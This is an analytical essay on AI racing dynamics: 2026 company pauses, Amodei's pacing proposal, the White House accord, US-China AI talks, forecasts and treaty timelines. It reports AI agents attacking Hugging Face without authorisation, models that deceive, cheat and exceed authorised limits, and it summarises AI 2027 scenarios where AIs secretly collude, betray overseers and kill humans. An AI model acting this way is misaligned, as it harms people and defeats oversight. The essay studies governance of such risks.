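How much a pause helps rivals depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, roughly the pace found in recent measurements, a rival that kept working would increase that length by about 8% during a two-week pause and eightfold during a one-year pause. The August pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work, so they probably gave rivals little advantage.

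The September pause may have hurt OpenAI more. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Google, which was not bound by any agreement to pause, announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days later.

Both companies paused voluntarily within six months of the magazine Transformer's report on Anthropic's February change, so the report's title, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was premature. But each company was responding to harm its own systems had already caused. A developer whose agents attack outsiders may face lawsuits, lose customers and invite regulation, so stopping can be in its interest even if every rival continues. A company has less incentive to stop when the danger falls mostly on other people. The firms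 in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which count only their own losses, often would not stop in that case.

### A call to slow down together

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. It links to an open letter from July that had already used the phrase "pacing the frontier" as its title. The letter was not binding, and a company lost nothing by ignoring it.

Two developments had persuaded Amodei that companies should improve their models more slowly. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might take over computers across the entire internet.

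He had thought earlier proposals for a pause, such as a well-known 2023 letter, made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available at the time. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so he believes researchers could now make good use of even an extra year or two.

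Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

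The second and third steps are harder because a rival would gain so much by staying out. If abilities kept doubling every four months, a developer that ignored a one- to two-year delay would end up 8 to 64 times ahead of the others. Amodei accepts that pacing would not require companies to stop training, so the actual lead might be smaller, but it would still be far larger than any lead at stake in the summer's pauses.

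OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

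Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released model but would not end the race. A company could still use its unreleased models to build better ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress also makes cheating more tempting.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can be careful without an agreement, but not what happens when being careful means losing to a less careful rival.

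Two months later, on 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could lose control to superintelligence. He urged AI researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Another objection concerns Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company equally preserves the leader's advantage, so companies further behind have a reason to refuse it even if they accept the safety argument. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

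### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators were the closest any of these plans came to verification. Amodei wants them to check whether companies follow their own safety rules, report incidents and help assess how developers train models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors usually act for a regulator that can punish the bank. An evaluator invited by a company can report a violation but has no comparable power to stop it.

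Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks the companies have not delivered the full access they promised. One reason is that they have trade secrets to protect. States object to inspectors for the same reason, and the companies had not adopted sealed computers or similar methods to address this concern.

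Amodei hopes that competition can spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. Once a few people do this, he says, other companies take an interest in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match the commitment on evaluators fits this account, although OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face attack.

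The mechanism is a form of selection that rewards caution. It probably works best for practices that cost little compared with the value of a good recruit, and slowing down for a year would cost far more. Amodei also admits that a leading company has more influence on others and that its lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

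Amodei's second essay also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI could take over its own improvement, and slower frontier development. He wants states to remain free to go further. An attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal law to replace their rules, failed. A law could bind companies that never volunteered, and courts could punish those that broke it. But Mowshowitz warns that a reluctant company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without honestly examining its risks.

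Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic would recognise this, and whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei's answer to the second question would show whether he doubts that other developers would comply or thinks a pause is undesirable even if they did. Better verification could help only with doubts about compliance.

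### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

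The accord included fierce competitors, among them Meta, whose chief executive had doubted the need for a joint slowdown two weeks earlier. The companies may have been able to agree because the accord committed them to little. None of the measures the Associated Press described would by itself make a company develop AI more slowly.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company can leave or ignore it without legal penalty. Auditors may discover violations, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. Voluntary promises worked well in the evolutionary models because teams that signed them also agreed to be punished for breaking them.

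Developers that stayed out, including every Chinese developer, avoided paying for auditors and some embarrassment if the auditors found a problem. This advantage was small only because the signatories gave up so little. If the signatories had accepted a strict limit on training, an outsider could have overtaken them.

### The United States and China

The accord could not restrain Chinese companies, and neither could any other agreement among only American companies. Amodei's third step was meant to solve this problem, but he also wants to keep China behind. He supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

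China's Global Times newspaper condemned his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Romero reports. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Trump also rejected a slowdown, but because he wanted the United States to win the AI race.

The two governments were nevertheless moving towards talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump's administration. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

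After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard, since it did little damage. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control".

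An incident channel could still reduce misunderstandings. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers without anyone's permission, American officials could quickly tell Beijing that they had not ordered it. China would have to decide whether to believe them, but a warning sent before China discovered the attack would be more convincing than a denial afterwards. The channel would not address the commitment problem, because neither side promises to build less.

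On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and said AI must stay under human control.

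The leaders therefore discussed AI before the deadline, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue. The two countries' new trade board, by contrast, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

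The most specific promise reported from Shenzhen was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to this, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that the promise did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Even a written version would be difficult to check, as Harack and colleagues expect of detailed rules on AI-controlled weapons. Cheating could also bring an advantage, because an army that lets AI decide may act faster than one that waits for an officer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure might rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear rules on which decisions people must make. Humans could then be involved in every decision but only approve what the machine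 recommended.

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a significant change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China catch up. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

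Other American policies made the race harder to end by agreement. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would rule out Patell and Guest's idea of reassuring rivals by keeping chips there.

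By late November, the dialogue had not visibly limited what either country could build, so a third country gained no special advantage by staying out of it. Neither side had yet asked the other to give up anything that would affect who wins the AI race. The talks may make later limits easier to negotiate, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### The role of AI in these agreements

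AI systems helped bring about these steps mainly by frightening people. The intrusions led to the pauses and were one of the two reasons for Amodei's call to slow down. As far as the public record shows, no AI system mediated between the companies or governments, proposed the terms they accepted or enforced those terms. Executives and officials may have used chatbots to draft or summarise documents, but that would not have given either side a new way to trust the other.

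Amodei expects AI to become one of the best tools for defending against carelessly built or misused AI. Evaluators could also use it to search a developer's records for signs of a violation. In 2026, however, companies and governments still relied on promises that could be withdrawn. The largest known act of cooperation by AI systems at that time was an unauthorised attack.

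## Forecasts, surveys and scenarios about timing

AI might eventually let rivals trust each other's promises, but the timing objection is that this will come too late. To halt competitive selection, AI has to make enforceable agreements possible before it gives one actor the means to win outright, before fear of losing leads a rival to strike first, and before selection changes the values of those who would be bargaining. In short:

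date of enforceable agreement < earliest of (outright win, first strike, changed values)

An actor that has already won the competition does not need a deal. Parties whose values have been changed by competition might still make one, but it would protect only the values they still had.

Slowing AI down gives rivals more time to reach an agreement if AI can enforce a treaty before it can let one of them win outright. Suppose AI could enforce a treaty once it can complete tasks that take a person a month, and could let one rival win outright once it can complete tasks 64 times as long. Task length would have to double six times between the two levels, so rivals would have two years to reach an agreement if it doubles every four months, and four years if it doubles every eight. If winning takes less ability than enforcing a treaty, slower progress only lengthens the dangerous period, unless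 people use the time to make agreements work with weaker AI.

### Forecasts of powerful AI

METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. These figures measure what AI can do for its owner and don't show whether a rival would trust it.

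Forecasts of when more advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, expects AI to take over all AI research and development by the end of 2028, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The forecasting website Metaculus gives a later date for a "general AI system" that must pass several tests, including assembling a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events.

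| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | End of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

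The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A company could automate its own research years before its AI met that standard, so Kokotajlo and the panel disagree less than their dates suggest. The experts' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

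None of these dates is a forecast of when one actor could win outright. If Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome well-protected nuclear weapons, such a win could come much later than AGI or never. A first strike could come earlier, since it depends on what a rival believes.

### How long treaties take

These major arms treaties took between 21 months and 12½ years from the start of formal talks to entry into force:

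| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 21 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 35 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
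| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years |

In the example with two years between the two levels of ability, talks as quick as New START's would finish three months early, while talks as slow as those on anti-ballistic missiles would finish eleven months late. New START was unusually easy to negotiate because it replaced an earlier treaty with similar inspections. The United States and China would have to begin formal negotiations by spring 2027 to meet Kokotajlo's date at New START's speed.

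A crisis can speed up negotiations. After years of failed talks and the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators in Moscow settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. But the table includes only treaties that took effect, so it omits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. AI could draft texts and check proposals faster than diplomats, but START I's delays came mainly from years of argument about missile defence and from the breakup of the Soviet Union before the treaty took effect.

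The Center for American Progress, a think tank, warned that no one should expect the US–China talks planned for September 2026 to produce an AI treaty. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much more ambitious deal, "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual members give Plan A a 3–15% chance, and that the project's analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combining the 48% figure with the 5–20% range gives roughly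 a 3–10% chance that a deal happens and works for a decade. These estimates come from people who want the deal, and no comparable agreement exists to test them against.

### A survey of experts on competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

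Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts considered a future with no new precautions and one with practical, cost-effective ones:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With precautions |
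|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Precautions reduced the estimated risk from competition more than the risk from concentrated power, although the estimate for competition was lower to begin with. The experts may therefore think that racing is easier to restrain. That would be a reason not to accept a single enforcer merely to stop a race, since doing so would increase the risk that is harder to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so some experts may have imagined company safety rules and others a treaty. The survey also did not ask which measures would work.

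Saeri and colleagues caution that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with proven records, and may have been more worried than other experts. The question also concerned unsafe products released in a race, not the slow loss of values. The survey is evidence that many specialists see serious danger from racing before 2030, but it does not show whether an agreement could come first.

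### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In both, American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor called Consensus-1. The scenario gives an argument for how an AI enforcer could work, but it cannot show that these events are likely. If developers can make a superintelligence follow a written specification, they can make it follow a treaty. Each country then gradually replaces its chips with new ones that can run only the treaty's AI.

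Replacing the chips is meant to make cheating increasingly dangerous. If a country breaks the treaty when 30% of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight that 30% as well as its rival. Once most of the chips have been replaced, the new ones are also used to search for hidden data centres. Neither country has to find every old chip or trust the other's intentions.

This works less well between unequal rivals. In one ending, the leading American project has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival, or 5 units to 1. Suppose military strength is proportional to computing power. With 30% of its chips replaced, the American side would still control 3.5 units, against 2.5 for China and the treaty's AI combined. Until it had replaced 40%, it could break the treaty and expect to win. The stronger side might therefore have to replace many of its chips before the weaker side could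 rely on the deal.

The argument also depends on both countries knowing what their own AI systems want:

- **The race ending.** Both AI systems have goals that their developers did not intend. They build Consensus-1 to carry out a compromise between themselves, and in 2030 it kills nearly all humans.
- **The slowdown ending.** The American AI serves its overseers, but the Chinese one secretly betrays China in return for a share of space. The public treaty hides their real deal, and in 2030 AI systems on both sides help to overthrow China's government.

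Consensus-1 ends the rivalry both times, but each time at least one government has agreed to something it did not understand. Inspecting the chips would not reveal this, because the problem is what the program's designers wanted.

In the slowdown ending, the two governments consider a verified deal in December 2027 but do not trust the equipment, so they do nothing. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and the AI systems make their deal in July. By then, American leaders have already chosen to race, and China has vaguely threatened war. The enforcer arrives in time only because nobody attacks during those months.

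The scenario also follows one dominant American company. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead by early 2026. In that case, a joint successor might have to satisfy several AI systems, and any system left out could have a reason to resist.

### A gradual path between domination and erosion

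Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has sketched a path that could begin before superintelligence exists. She proposes that groups of humans and AI systems make agreements that benefit all their members. Her aim is to avoid both domination by one actor and competition that wears away everything except what helps people compete.

Many such agreements fail today because it takes too much effort to find partners, learn what they want, negotiate and check that they comply. AI representatives could do much of this work for people, and better verification would let them trust the results. Members could then use some of their gains for shared protection, such as secure software and early detection of new diseases. As attacks became less rewarding and membership more valuable, more people and AI systems would join.

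This path addresses the timing objection directly, since people could start building many of the tools with today's AI. It relies on several assumptions:

- AI progress stays fairly continuous for at least several more years, and no actor gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Current training methods can produce powerful AI systems that are trustworthy enough to be allies.
- Defence is cheap enough to leave a surplus for things people value.

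Ammann admits that her path may help little if AI improves very suddenly. She guesses that the world favours defence because space offers so much room that expanding would take fewer resources than fighting. One reader objected that algae spread into contested water as well as open water. Another suggested that verification could help even where attack takes fewer resources than defence, because members who could prove their weapons were only defensive could build more of them without alarming others.

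Ammann also recognises that bargaining favours those who start with more. In her illustration, Alice has two units, Bob has one, and both double their resources every year. Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier, which may be acceptable if everyone is becoming rich. But if Alice's resources grew 2.2-fold each year while Bob's still doubled, her lead would widen from 2:1 to more than 5:1 in a decade. Mutually beneficial agreements would not stop competitive selection unless they also limited such differences in growth.

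### Whether interim agreements could buy time

Even a temporary agreement could answer the timing objection by postponing the danger while engineers build better verification and governments negotiate a stronger one. Most of the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, but Plan A would spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Plan A would slow AI progress, make research public, spread the technology widely and keep the changes reversible. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly suggests slowing down at home and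 offering mutual inspections of entire laboratories. But if China could progress without American help, the United States might lose its lead.

The United States and China could start preparing before either agreed to slow down. IFP, another American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would shorten later negotiations without committing either country to a treaty.

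An agreement that eventually failed could still be useful, depending on what happened while it lasted. If the 48% risk of collapse or serious impairment were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have an 82% chance of lasting three years.

The deal could leave the world in a worse position if it collapsed. By then, rivals might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as when they signed it, so the race would resume at a much faster pace. Plan A would require them to destroy the data centres built since the agreement. This is another commitment problem, because each side would have to destroy its new computers just when it most wanted to use them. Letting each side disable the other's new data centres might help, but would also make a surprise attack more tempting.

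Hidden projects could also catch up. Plan A relies on about 99% of AI computing power being in large data centres that countries could declare. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 5% of advanced chips would remain unaccounted for. Small hidden projects would struggle to keep pace with open ones that were still improving. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the danger of hidden projects as one reason to reject a complete and permanent pause, since they gain more the longer everyone else stands still. But Plan A itself pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, so the danger could return then.

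Interim agreements also need political support before the deadline they are meant to postpone. Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that American leaders would connect AI safety with China policy by 2028, and thought taking over the AI companies might prove more popular with them. Fear could produce the necessary support, as it did for the test ban, but only if the event that caused it left rivals able and willing to negotiate.

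Even a successful slowdown might not stop values from changing. Under Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. A citizens' dividend supports the rest. Dafoe suggested that industrial states treated people well partly because those states needed people's work and support. Plan A would remove much of the need for people's work while superintelligence was still years away, so they would have to protect the dividend and their political power by other means.
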